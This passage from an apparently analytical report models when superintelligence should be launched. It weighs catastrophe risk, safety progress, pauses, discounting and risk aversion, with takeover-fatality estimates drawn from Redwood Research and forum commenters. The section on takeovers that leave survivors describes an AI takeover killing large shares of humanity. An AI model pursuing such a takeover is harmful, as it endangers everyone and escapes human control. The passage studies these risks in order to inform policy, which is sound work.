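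Greenblatt's plans come closer to this. Plan A, with a risk of 7%, requires strong international cooperation and gives developers ten years for extensive safety work. Plan E, with a risk of 75%, involves almost no dedicated effort. If the ten years accounted for the whole difference in risk, each year would remove about 21% of the remaining risk. But the plans also differ in how much people spend and how well governments cooperate, so 21% is too high an estimate for time alone.

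### Could a five-year slowdown halve the risk?

In a 2025 forum exchange, one writer argued that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less, made for the sake of safety, could at least halve the risk by massively increasing the total amount of safety work. Halving the risk over five years corresponds to a rate of safety progress of about 13% a year. The other writer doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, but admitted giving little support for this. Barnett's point about the need for feedback from real use supports a similar view.

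The table applies the simplest break-even formula to a five-year delay, during which 3.75% of people die, on the assumption that AI would have saved them all. For the skeptical view, it uses a delay that eliminates a twentieth of the risk. All figures except the initial risk are in percentage points.

| Initial risk | Removed by halving | Needed | Removed by a one-twentieth cut | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
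| 1% | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.05 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 10 | 3.4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 25 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A delay that halves the risk of catastrophe breaks even at an initial risk of about 7%. At an initial risk of 20%, halving it removes about three times as much risk as the delay needs to break even, while at 1% it removes far too little. A delay that eliminates only a twentieth of the risk needs an initial risk of about 44%. If AI would cure diseases without defeating aging, a delay that halves the risk breaks even at an initial risk of about 2.5%.

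According to McAleese, returns may diminish because researchers solve the easiest problems first. But the number of researchers has been growing, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn which techniques the first superintelligence will use. He guesses that these factors roughly cancel out and that a year of work removes about one percentage point of risk, which would take it from 50% to near zero in 50 years.

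At a risk of 50%, one percentage point is more than the 0.4 that a one-year delay needs to break even. However, McAleese claims only that his estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough for his purpose, comparing AI with much smaller dangers such as asteroids, but not for this calculation. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 points, and at the low end of that range a one-year delay would not break even.

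His straight-line estimate also implies that researchers eliminate a growing share of the remaining risk each year, since one percentage point is 2% of a 50% risk but 10% of a 10% risk. If they instead eliminated a constant 2% of the remaining risk each year, a year's work would remove only 0.2 points once the risk had fallen to 10%.

Other forum writers' guesses are even further apart. Two who considered how a leading AI company might behave estimated that doubling the effort spent on reducing AI risk would change the risk by a relative 3% and 0.4% or so, respectively. If the risk starts at 20%, those changes are 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points. Another commenter thought that doing a huge amount of fairly conventional research very well could cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%.

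Someone objected that a 90% reduction couldn't be right because the methods would tend to work or fail together. Suppose they would eliminate 90% of the risk if some shared assumption about AI is correct, and none of it otherwise. If the assumption has a 70% chance of being correct, the risk falls from 50% to 18.5%, rather than to the 5% that a full 90% reduction would give. The risk still falls by more than 30 percentage points, so the objection weakens the case for the research but doesn't refute it.

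A delay can be worthwhile even if it removes only part of the risk. The philosopher William MacAskill, who favors a pause when AI reaches human level, made this point to a commenter who thought that only a very long pause could bring some AI risks down to an acceptable level. MacAskill would rather ask how much good a slowdown does in expectation. The break-even calculation uses the same standard, and a delay that lowers the risk from 50% to 40% easily meets it, even though 40% is still a terrible risk to take.

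### Catastrophes from other causes

While people wait for a safer superintelligence, something else might kill them. Let *r* be the rate of safety progress and *h* the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, and assume that a successful launch would prevent it. If developers launch now, people survive with probability 1 − P. If developers wait a year, people must survive both the year and a launch at the lower risk, which has a probability of (1 − *h*)(1 − P + *r*P). Subtracting one from the other, and leaving out the tiny product *hr*P, gives the net yearly reduction in risk:

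*r*P − *h*(1 − P)

Background risk is multiplied by 1 − P for the same reason as deaths during the delay.

McAleese takes his figures for background risk from Ord. Asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and similar continuing risks add up to about 0.003% a year. He calculates that if these were the only risks besides AI, people could delay AI for a thousand years without adding much risk. Future technologies are more of a threat. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, and other technologies, including unforeseen ones, bring the total to about 8%.

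Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.08% a year. With P at 20% and safety progress at 5% a year, a one-year delay removes 1 percentage point of risk, and background risk adds back 0.06. But if half of the danger falls in the five years after some technology becomes widely available, *h* is about 0.8% in those years, and background risk offsets the benefit of a delay as much as all the deaths from disease and aging do. These estimates are for existential catastrophe, which could leave survivors, so they somewhat overstate the chance that everyone dies.

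That possibility is the best argument for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies arrive. If it is aligned, it can help people deal with the later dangers, which they would otherwise face without its help before facing AI as well. McAleese objects that hurrying also reduces the time for alignment research, and he would prefer to slow down every dangerous technology together. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make the technologies safer. If the yearly danger depends solely on how advanced technology is, slowing everything down prolongs the dangerous period.

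The formula also gives a simple rule, which one forum writer derived from a model of when to launch. Waiting raises the chance of survival as long as

P > *h*/(*r* + *h*)

If safety progress is 10% a year and background risk, *h*, is 0.1% a year, waiting helps until P has fallen to about 1%. This threshold is based only on whether humanity survives. Adding the 0.75% of people who die each year to *h* raises it to about 8%, so ordinary deaths provide more of the reason to accept a risky launch than other catastrophes do.

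The same writer points out that governments may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would be willing to launch AI at a 9% risk of catastrophe, even if the right threshold for humanity were 1%.

Smaller disasters matter too if they make the eventual launch more dangerous. The forum writer who expects a slowdown to halve the risk also puts the yearly chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or pandemic, that could leave AI under worse governance than a cautious government would provide at roughly 1%. If such a shock raised P from 10% to 30%, this possibility would add 0.2 percentage points of risk per year of delay.

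### How a pause can backfire

A pause can also make the AI itself more dangerous, for example by shifting development to countries or companies that take less care. Suppose a careful developer can reduce the risk from 20% to 14% by waiting a year, but a rival whose system carries a 35% risk might launch first. If the chance of the rival launching first is 25%, the overall risk after the pause is 19.25%, and the pause has removed less than one point instead of six. If that chance is above 29%, the pause increases the risk.

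Supporters can reply that they want a global pause. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, its author answers that calling a national pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee a global one will follow. The author also opposes a global pause, because a world government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of pause, since permanently banning all advanced AI would require much more power than checking a few large data centers for two years.

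Another danger is a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the pause. When development resumes, developers can use all of it at once, so AI may improve very suddenly and leave researchers little time to study each new system. McAleese worries more that as hardware gets cheaper, more organizations can afford to create a superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team. The more organizations there are, the harder it becomes for them all to agree on anything.

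One forum writer considers a ban on training models above a certain amount of computing power, and assumes that the minimum computing power needed for a world-destroying system falls by a factor of about three each year. After five years, a project would need only about a three-hundredth of the original amount, so the government would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor far more computers. Slowing production of advanced chips would help, though McAleese expects chip manufacturers to resist.

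War could also end a pause. McAleese expects a war between major powers to make cooperation on AI much harder and competition fiercer, so a pause that depends on cooperation might end just when governments had become least careful.

All of these effects reduce *r*, and if they are strong enough they make it negative. They are good reasons to doubt that a poorly enforced pause would come close to halving the risk, but they don't show that every pause would fail. The forum writer who considers the ban accepts that overhang and competition are real problems, but thinks it would be worse to continue when a model looks as if it could be very dangerous.

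### When a takeover leaves survivors

One way to correct estimates of takeover risk before using them as P is to apply Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would be about as bad as 60% of people dying. Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. A 30% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity on average would then count as 15%.

People disagree about that share. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, large fractions of people would die but literal extinction seems unlikely. One forum commenter thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions. An AI would gain very little by killing people, perhaps a billionth more resources. But rapid industrial growth could make the planet uninhabitable, and an AI in a hurry might not accept even a delay of about a month to prevent that. Another commenter expects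 89% of people to die on average, because humans would fight back and a conflict would probably end either with few deaths or with extinction.

The notes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggest that most people should act much the same whether they expect an AI takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people. That is reasonable for someone mainly concerned with who controls the long-term future, but the difference is large for someone who counts only existing lives. If a one-year delay has to remove 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk to break even, it would have to remove 0.83 points of takeover risk if a takeover killed 90% of people, and 3 points if it killed 25%.

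Even this treats survivors as if they had lost nothing. If a successful launch would have given people 60 more years and a takeover leaves survivors with their ordinary 40, each survivor loses a third of those 60 years. A takeover that kills half of humanity is then about two-thirds as bad as extinction. If a successful launch would have given people 1,400 years, the same takeover is about 99% as bad as extinction, because survivors lose nearly as much as the dead. The correction for survivors therefore matters most to those who expect modest benefits from AI, and could nearly disappear for those who expect AI to defeat aging, unless the AI that took over gave people its medicine anyway.

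### If a delay only postpones the catastrophe

The simplest formula leaves out the years that people live before the launch. Those years can justify a delay even if it doesn't reduce the risk at all. The skeptic about delay in the 2025 exchange agreed that postponing an asteroid strike would be worthwhile, but objected that postponing AI also postpones medicine that could save people who would otherwise die waiting.

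Suppose an AI launch takes place a year late and the risk that it kills everyone is still P. If it does kill everyone, the delay has given each person about one more year of life. If it succeeds, people have lost an average of *L* years each because new medicine came late. The delay is worthwhile if P is greater than (1 − P)*L*, which means that P must be greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

If 0.75% of people die during the year and each would have gained 20 years from AI's cures, *L* is 0.15 years. The table shows the result for this case and two that are more optimistic.

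| What a successful launch achieves | Average loss from a one-year delay | Risk above which postponement alone is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Cures that add 20 years | 0.15 years | 13% |
| Slower aging that adds 100 years | 0.75 years | 43% |
| The mortality of a healthy 20-year-old | 10.5 years | 91% |

With P at 20% and cures that add 20 years, the government in the earlier example should wait even if safety research achieves nothing. If AI would defeat aging, the extra year is worth very little by comparison, so leaving it out of the simplest formula hardly matters unless the risk is extremely high.

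The forum writer who expects a slowdown to halve the risk guesses that someone with ordinary values who cared only about existing people would delay indefinitely if the launch would kill more than about 5% to 20% of them on average. The first row of the table falls within that range. The calculation also leads to an indefinite delay if neither the risk nor the expected benefits change, because it will favor waiting another year each time it is repeated.

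## Choosing the length of a delay

The calculations so far test whether a delay of a fixed length is worthwhile. Someone who controls the launch can choose any length, and the best choice depends on the gains and losses from each extra year of waiting. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a model to calculate the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

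### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching at all. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone gets the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore gives people more expected years of life than never launching if

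(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any catastrophe risk below 97%. If AI cures diseases without defeating aging, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits rise if life after the launch is also better, especially when AI adds few years. They become 98.6% and 66.7% when a year after launch is worth twice a year before it, and 99.7% and 93.3% when it is worth ten times as much.

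In the comments on the LessWrong version of the paper, a reader took the first result to mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable. Bostrom replied that this was a misleading way to put it. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is no higher than that, and it leaves out much else that matters, including the option of launching later. If the risk is 90% today and will be 45% next year, launching today is better than never launching but much worse than waiting a year.

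### Expected life from a launch at any date

To compare launch dates, Bostrom assumes that people face a constant yearly risk of death, m0, before the launch and a lower constant risk, m1, after a successful launch. If people have an average of 40 years left to live before the launch, m0 is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If that average rises to 1,400 years after a successful launch, m1 is about 0.07% a year.

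Catastrophe risk falls as safety research advances. If it starts at P0, a launch after *t* years carries a risk of

P(t) = P0 × e^(−*rt*)

Here *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105, slightly more than 0.10 because the risk shrinks throughout the year.

The expected years of life from launching at time *t* are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0*t*))/m0 + e^(−m0*t*) × (1 − P(t))/m1

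The first part is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow a success.

Suppose the initial risk is 20%. Launching immediately gives 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years of life. If safety progress cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, a five-year delay lowers it to 11.8%, but at the model's death rate 12% of people die while waiting. Expected life is then 1,094 years, so a five-year delay is slightly worse than none, and the best launch date must be earlier than that.

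### When to stop waiting

The best date comes from comparing a launch today with one a year later. Waiting the extra year has three effects on an average person:

- The risk of catastrophe falls by about *r*P, which is worth *r*P × 1,400 years.
- The person dies during the year with probability m0 and loses a 1 − P chance of 1,400 years.
- The person lives through the year, which is worth one year whatever happens at the launch.

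Dividing everything by 1,400 turns the last gain into 1/1,400, which is m1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*r*P > m0(1 − P) − m1

This is the stopping rule. It resembles the rule for background risk, with ordinary deaths in place of other catastrophes and a small allowance for the years lived before the launch. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes fewer percentage points, while more of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch. At some point the two sides are equal, and people should launch. Solving for P gives the risk at which this happens:

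P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + *r*)

With safety progress of 10% a year, P* is 18.6%. The risk takes 8.1 months to fall to that level from 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. Both figures match Bostrom's table of optimal delays.

The longer delay adds far more expected life. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises expected life from 700 years to about 910. If the initial risk is 20%, waiting 8.1 months raises expected life from 1,120 years to 1,120.8, so on the model's assumptions, launching immediately loses only about ten months.

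If safety research makes no progress, the rule gives the same 97% limit as the choice between now and never. People should launch at once if the risk is below that limit and never launch if it is above, because waiting another year doesn't change the choice. With any progress, the risk eventually falls below the limit, so "never" appears in the table only where progress is zero.

### How long would people live afterwards?

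Another commenter objected that the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary, and that a figure of a million or a billion years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but said the objection fails once the model includes discounting and values each extra year of life less than the one before.

The objection is weak even without those additions, provided that safety is improving. The table assumes safety progress of 10% a year.

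| Life expectancy after launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 140 years | 71% | 3.6 years | 12.3 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 1 billion years | Nearly 100% | 4.8 months | 9.1 years |

Raising the assumed life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the wait by only about three months when the risk starts at 50%. A longer future makes a death during the wait worse, but it makes a failed launch worse by the same proportion. The years lived before the launch become negligible, so people maximize their chance of being alive after it. Lowering the figure matters much more. If AI adds 20 years to life rather than more than a thousand, the wait when the risk starts at 20% is 10.8 years instead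 of eight months.

### Fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

Bostrom finds that the optimal delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. The table gives his optimal delays and the risk at which to launch under the rule.

| Safety progress per year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
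| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

Faster safety progress affects the best length of delay in two opposite ways. It makes a safer launch worth waiting for, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more, but it also means that any given level of safety is reached sooner. When progress is very slow, people should launch at once. For example, if research removes 1% of a 50% risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point but reduces people's chance of living until the launch by 2.5%. When progress is very fast, people should wait for a much safer launch, but this takes only a year or two.

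If the initial risk is 50%, waiting becomes worthwhile once safety research progresses at about 2.3% a year. The optimal delay is longest, at 9.6 years, when progress is between 7% and 8% a year, and shortens as progress gets faster. A short optimal delay can therefore result from either very fast or very slow progress. Two people who both favor waiting two years may have opposite views of how well the research is going, and would then react differently to news that it had slowed down.

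One entry in the table on LessWrong is wrong. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it gives a delay of 14.3 years, the same as for 80%. The formula gives 31.4 years, as a commenter who recoded the model also found. The other entries in the row agree with the formula, so this looks like a copying mistake. Bostrom calls the paper version 1.0, links to the page for future revisions, and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

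### Caring less about later years

So far, the model has given a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year for pure time preference and the model's constant hazards, remaining life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 discounted years, without superintelligence and 32.6 after a successful launch. Superintelligence therefore less than doubles the discounted value of remaining life, even though it multiplies the expected length by 35, from 40 years to 1,400.

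Discounting future years can reverse the decision. Suppose the catastrophe risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress. Without discounting, launching gives 700 expected years of life and never launching gives 40, so people should launch. At a discount rate of 3%, launching gives 16.3 discounted years (half of 32.6) and never launching gives 18.2, so people should never launch. The highest risk at which they should launch, with no safety progress, falls from 97% to 44%. At 50% risk, the decision changes when the discount rate passes about 2.4%, so people should still launch at Bostrom's low rate of 1.5%.

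Discounting changes the stopping rule in a simple way. If ρ is the discount rate, waiting is worthwhile as long as

(*r* + ρ)P > m0(1 − P) − m1

A discount rate has the same effect on the rule as faster safety progress, although it does not lower the risk itself. Waiting a year postpones a possible catastrophe by a year, and someone who discounts the future regards a later catastrophe as less bad. In the example with 10% progress, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 8.1 months to 2.6 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it is 50%.

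When progress is very slow, the recommended waits can be longer than a human lifetime. With progress of 0.1% a year and a 3% discount rate, the recommended wait in Bostrom's table is 142 years from an initial risk of 50%, and 612 years from 80%. At the model's hazard, fewer than 2,000 of the 8.2 billion people now alive would still be living after 612 years. In reality, everyone the model counts would die before either wait ended.

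How much discounting should affect the result depends on whether it is reasonable to care less about one's own later life merely because it is later. Economists commonly use discount rates of about 3%, but these often also reflect the expectation that people will become richer, which is a separate reason to give later benefits less weight. Someone who rejects pure impatience should set ρ to zero.

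### A better life after the launch

Superintelligence might also make each year of life better, but without discounting this hardly changes the best launch date. If life after the launch is twice as good, a one-year delay deprives each survivor of one year of that better life, which is a tiny part of the 1,400 years they can expect. When the initial risk is 50%, the best delay shortens only from 9.4 years to 9.2.

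Discounting makes an early start on the better life much more important, and this can reverse the effect of discounting on the delay. The table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 10% a year. All the figures except the 9.2 years are Bostrom's.

| Discount rate | Life after launch equally good | Life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
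| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

An impatient person prefers a later AI launch if its only benefit is extra years of life far in the future, but an earlier launch if it would improve their life next year.

Bostrom says that discounting shortens the wait, instead of lengthening it, only if life after the launch is sufficiently better. The model implies that a year after the launch must be worth more than 1 + (m0 − m1)/*r* years before it. This threshold is 1.23 with progress of 10% a year and 3.4 with progress of 1%. Discounting therefore still lengthens some waits in the table for life twice as good. For example, with an initial risk of 80% and progress of 1%, the wait rises from 21.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 31.4 years at 5%.

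Even an enormous improvement in quality of life doesn't always justify launching immediately. With 10% progress, a 3% discount rate and an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 4.1 years if life becomes ten times as good and 3.6 years if it becomes infinitely good. In the infinite case, people care only about reaching the better life, and a short wait still improves their chances.

With the same improvement, never launching is also no longer the best choice at 50% risk with no progress. At a 3% discount rate, a successful launch that doubles the quality of life is worth 65 discounted years. A 50% chance of success is therefore worth about 32.5 years, well above the 18.2 from never launching, so people should launch at once. At 80% risk, launching is worth only 13 discounted years, so they should still never launch.

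Higher incomes are one of the main reasons to expect a better life. Anyone who chooses a quality weight with this in mind has already counted the income lost to a delay and shouldn't add it again.

### The death rate in the model

The short delays depend heavily on the model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which is far above today's 0.75%. In the model, 22% of people now alive, or 1.8 billion, die in the first ten years, compared with roughly 640 million based on population projections.

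To choose between launching AI now and never launching it, we need only the average remaining life expectancy of 40 years, because people would live out their ordinary lives if AI were never launched. But the best length for a delay depends on how many people will die in the next few years, and most people now alive will die much later.

With a constant hazard of 0.75%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to 6.0%, instead of 18.6%. From an initial risk of 20%, that takes 11.4 years instead of eight months, even though people still stand to gain 1,400 years. Launching after eight months would reduce expected life to about 1,134 years, from about 1,219 with the longer delay.

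The correct figure lies between these two, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. If their death rate starts at 0.75% and rises by 3.8% a year, their average remaining life is still about 40 years, as in Bostrom's model, but more of the deaths come later. The stopping rule still applies, with the death rate taken at the time of the decision.

| Death rate before launch | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
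|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year, constant | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.75% a year, rising by 3.8% a year | 8.4 years | 14.9 years |
| 0.75% a year, constant | 11.4 years | 20.1 years |

The assumed rise in the death rate is somewhat faster than projected. The projected death rate of people now alive is about 0.9% ten years from now, and a rise at that pace gives a wait of 9.7 years if the risk starts at 20%. Under either assumption, the wait is much closer to 11 years than to eight months.

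The model's 2.5% would be about right if new treatments took about 30 years after the launch to reach people, since today's population would be much older by then. With a more ordinary lag of ten years and a starting risk of 20%, the best delay would be about six years.

A lower death rate also makes waiting worthwhile at slower rates of safety progress. In the original model, starting from 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile only if progress is above 9.2% a year, so the eight-month delay at 10% is close to the threshold. With a constant death rate of 0.75%, the threshold falls to 2.6%. This difference is important because hardly anyone has estimated the rate of progress. Someone who thinks it is between 3% and 9% should launch at once under the original death rate but wait under the lower one.

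Discounting and quality of life also have larger effects when fewer people die while waiting. The next table gives the best wait when the initial risk is 20%, again with 10% progress. The results of 2.6 years and immediate launch are from Bostrom.

| Assumptions about the value of later life | Death rate of 2.5% | Death rate of 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life equally good | 8.1 months | 11.4 years |
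| 3% discount rate, life equally good | 2.6 years | 13.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | Launch now | 2.4 years |

In the last row, deaths account for only about a third of what people lose by waiting, and the rest comes from postponing a better life. An impatient person who expects superintelligence to double the quality of life may therefore still favor a short delay, but mainly to get that improvement sooner rather than to prevent deaths. Someone who gives later years full weight should wait about a decade.

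Accounting for an aging population can also change the best choice from never launching to launching later. At 50% risk with no safety progress, a 3% discount rate and life equally good after the launch, it is best never to launch under the original model. If the death rate rises by 3.8% a year, it is best to launch once the rate passes 3.1%, in about 38 years. People then live their healthier years first and take the risk when they have less to lose, as a patient might put off a dangerous operation until the disease is worse. About half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

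### Would the launch keep receding?

A commenter on Bostrom's post suspects that people who followed the model would never launch. If the model's answer is a three-year wait, they could run it again a year later for everyone then alive and get another three-year wait.

The launch date stays the same as long as the risk keeps falling, because the rule depends on the current risk, not on how long people have already waited. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the original model recommends waiting 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45% and the recommended wait is 8.4 years.

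With realistic death rates and an initial catastrophe risk of 20%, people alive today would do best to launch in 8.4 years, since by then they will be older and dying faster. But the population will by then include children born in the meantime, and its death rate may still be close to 0.75%. If so, the best launch date for that population is about 11.4 years from now. Including these children each time people repeat the calculation would therefore postpone the launch by about three years, but would not postpone it indefinitely.

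People might agree to launch on the date the model recommends, then decide when it arrives that it is too soon, and keep postponing. Bostrom compares them to someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Ordinary discounting would explain this hesitation only if the swimmer's discount rate were about 50% a minute.

Endless postponement could also happen if everyone were consistent. The people who control the launch may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting suits them. By the time they are old enough to want a launch, younger people may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

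## Allowing for risk aversion

Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. A calculation based on expected years of life treats that bet as fair. It also counts a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as a life of 40, although many people care more about their next forty years than about forty years in the distant future. Someone who dislikes such gambles will accept less catastrophe risk in return for the benefits of AI. How much less depends on whether those benefits are mainly money or mainly years of life. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

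### How quickly extra income loses value

Relative risk aversion, or gamma, measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. When someone's income doubles, the value of their next dollar falls to half of what it was if gamma is 1, to a quarter if it is 2, and to an eighth if it is 3. A gamma of 1 corresponds to the logarithmic utility used so far to value lost income.

Suppose a woman is offered a coin flip that would halve her income on tails and raise it on heads. With a gamma of 1, she accepts if heads would at least double her income, but with a gamma of 2, she refuses no matter how much she could win. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2, and most of the estimates they cite for individuals are above 1.

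As before, let a year of life at today's consumption be worth six years' consumption, and let death have a value of zero. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the welfare from a year of life is

- 6 + ln(c) with gamma 1
- 7 − 1/c with gamma 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) with gamma 3

At today's consumption, all three formulas give 6 units, and the next dollar adds the same amount of welfare under each. The formulas diverge as people get richer. With gamma 2, the term 1/c shrinks toward zero, so welfare never exceeds 7 units a year, however high income rises. Economists call this bounded utility. Logarithmic utility rises slowly but without limit.

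### The largest one-off risk worth taking

Suppose people can keep their present income for life or take a single gamble that either kills them or makes them permanently richer. If the risk of death is p, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p) × u(after) is greater than u(before), where u is welfare per year. The largest tolerable risk is therefore

p = 1 − u(before)/u(after)

With logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in income lifts welfare from 6 units to 8.3, which justifies a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. With a risk-aversion coefficient (gamma) of 2, even unlimited income lifts welfare only from 6 to 7, so the largest tolerable risk is one in seven.

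| Income multiplied by | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, the first doubling of income accounts for most of the tolerable risk. Two people with a gamma of 3 could disagree about whether AI will make everyone ten times richer or a thousand times richer and still accept almost the same risk.

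### Running AI for a limited time

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones considers a planner who decides how many years to run an AI before shutting it down. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up for illustration.

One more year of use adds 10% to consumption in every later year but carries a 1% risk of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth v years' consumption, the expected loss is 1% × v, so the planner should continue until v reaches ten. In the United States today v is about six, but it rises as people get richer, because life gets better while each extra dollar matters less.

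| Gamma | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never turn the AI on, whatever the value of gamma. The expected loss in the first year would be 2% × 6, or 12% of consumption, which exceeds the gain of 10%.

The total risks in the table are lower than the one-off formula allows for the same gains. The formula gives the risk that would cancel the whole benefit, but Jones's planner stops earlier, as soon as one more year would do more harm than good. With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption would justify a one-off risk of up to 40%, but the planner accepts only 33%. With gamma 2, a 57% rise would justify up to 5.7%, and the planner accepts about 4%.

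People with different incomes would want to run the AI for different lengths of time. With gamma 2, an American who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years' consumption, and so would never want the AI turned on. Someone who consumes half the average values it at only 2.5 years' consumption, and would want to run the AI for 11 years, at a total risk of 11%.

### A permanent launch, with or without a singularity

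Jones also models a choice between launching AI permanently and never launching it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Launching carries a one-time risk of extinction, and if it succeeds, growth rises to 10%. In a more extreme version, the launch produces an economic singularity, in which income becomes infinite. He calculates the highest risk at which launching is better than not launching.

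| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With gamma 2, infinite income justifies a risk of 7.1%, half the one in seven that the one-off formula gives. The one-off formula assumes that people who refuse the gamble stay at today's income. In this model, their income grows by 2% a year anyway, which provides half the welfare gain that infinite income would. Growth of 10% justifies an even smaller risk, because the extra income takes years to build up.

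When gamma is 1 or less, a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. The result for a gamma of 1.01 shows that a ceiling on welfare doesn't guarantee caution. The ceiling at that value is 106 units a year, nearly 18 times today's welfare.

Longer lives change the answer much more than higher incomes do when gamma is 2 or 3. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. At a discount rate of 1% a year, this makes a life a third more valuable even if income stays the same, which justifies a 25% risk of extinction. Nearly all of the 26.5% in the last row comes from the extra years. Someone with a high gamma might refuse to risk extinction for wealth but accept a substantial risk for a cure for aging.

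### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

A forum writer extended the model with the shutdown date by letting income grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, which reduces the benefit of using it. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With gamma 2, the planner no longer uses the AI unless the discount rate is above about 7%.

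The writer then allowed a pause before the AI is turned on, during which safety research lowers the AI's yearly risk. In the first results, pausing was better only when gamma or the discount rate was low. The writer later found an error in the code, and in the corrected results pausing is better in more cases.

Suppose AI would raise growth to 30%, its yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of pause, and the discount rate is 2%. With a gamma of 2, the best pause is about 14 years. Without a pause, the planner would run the AI for 2.4 years, double consumption and accept a total risk of 2.4%. After the pause, the planner would run it for six years, and consumption would end up at eight times today's level, with a total risk of 1.5%. The pause raises expected welfare by only about 1%, because people with a gamma of 2 gain little from the extra income.

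### Why another model permits almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner compare two scenarios. In the first, AI never takes over economic decisions and income grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, AI does take over, which would produce much faster growth if it shares human goals and would cause extinction, either at once or later, if it doesn't. The table gives their results for growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%.

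| Type of risk | Limit the planner accepts | Gamma 0.7 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 1.5 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | Highest probability | Any below 100% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | Earliest date | 20 years | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Possible extinction after 50 years | Highest probability | Any | Any | 1.2% | None |
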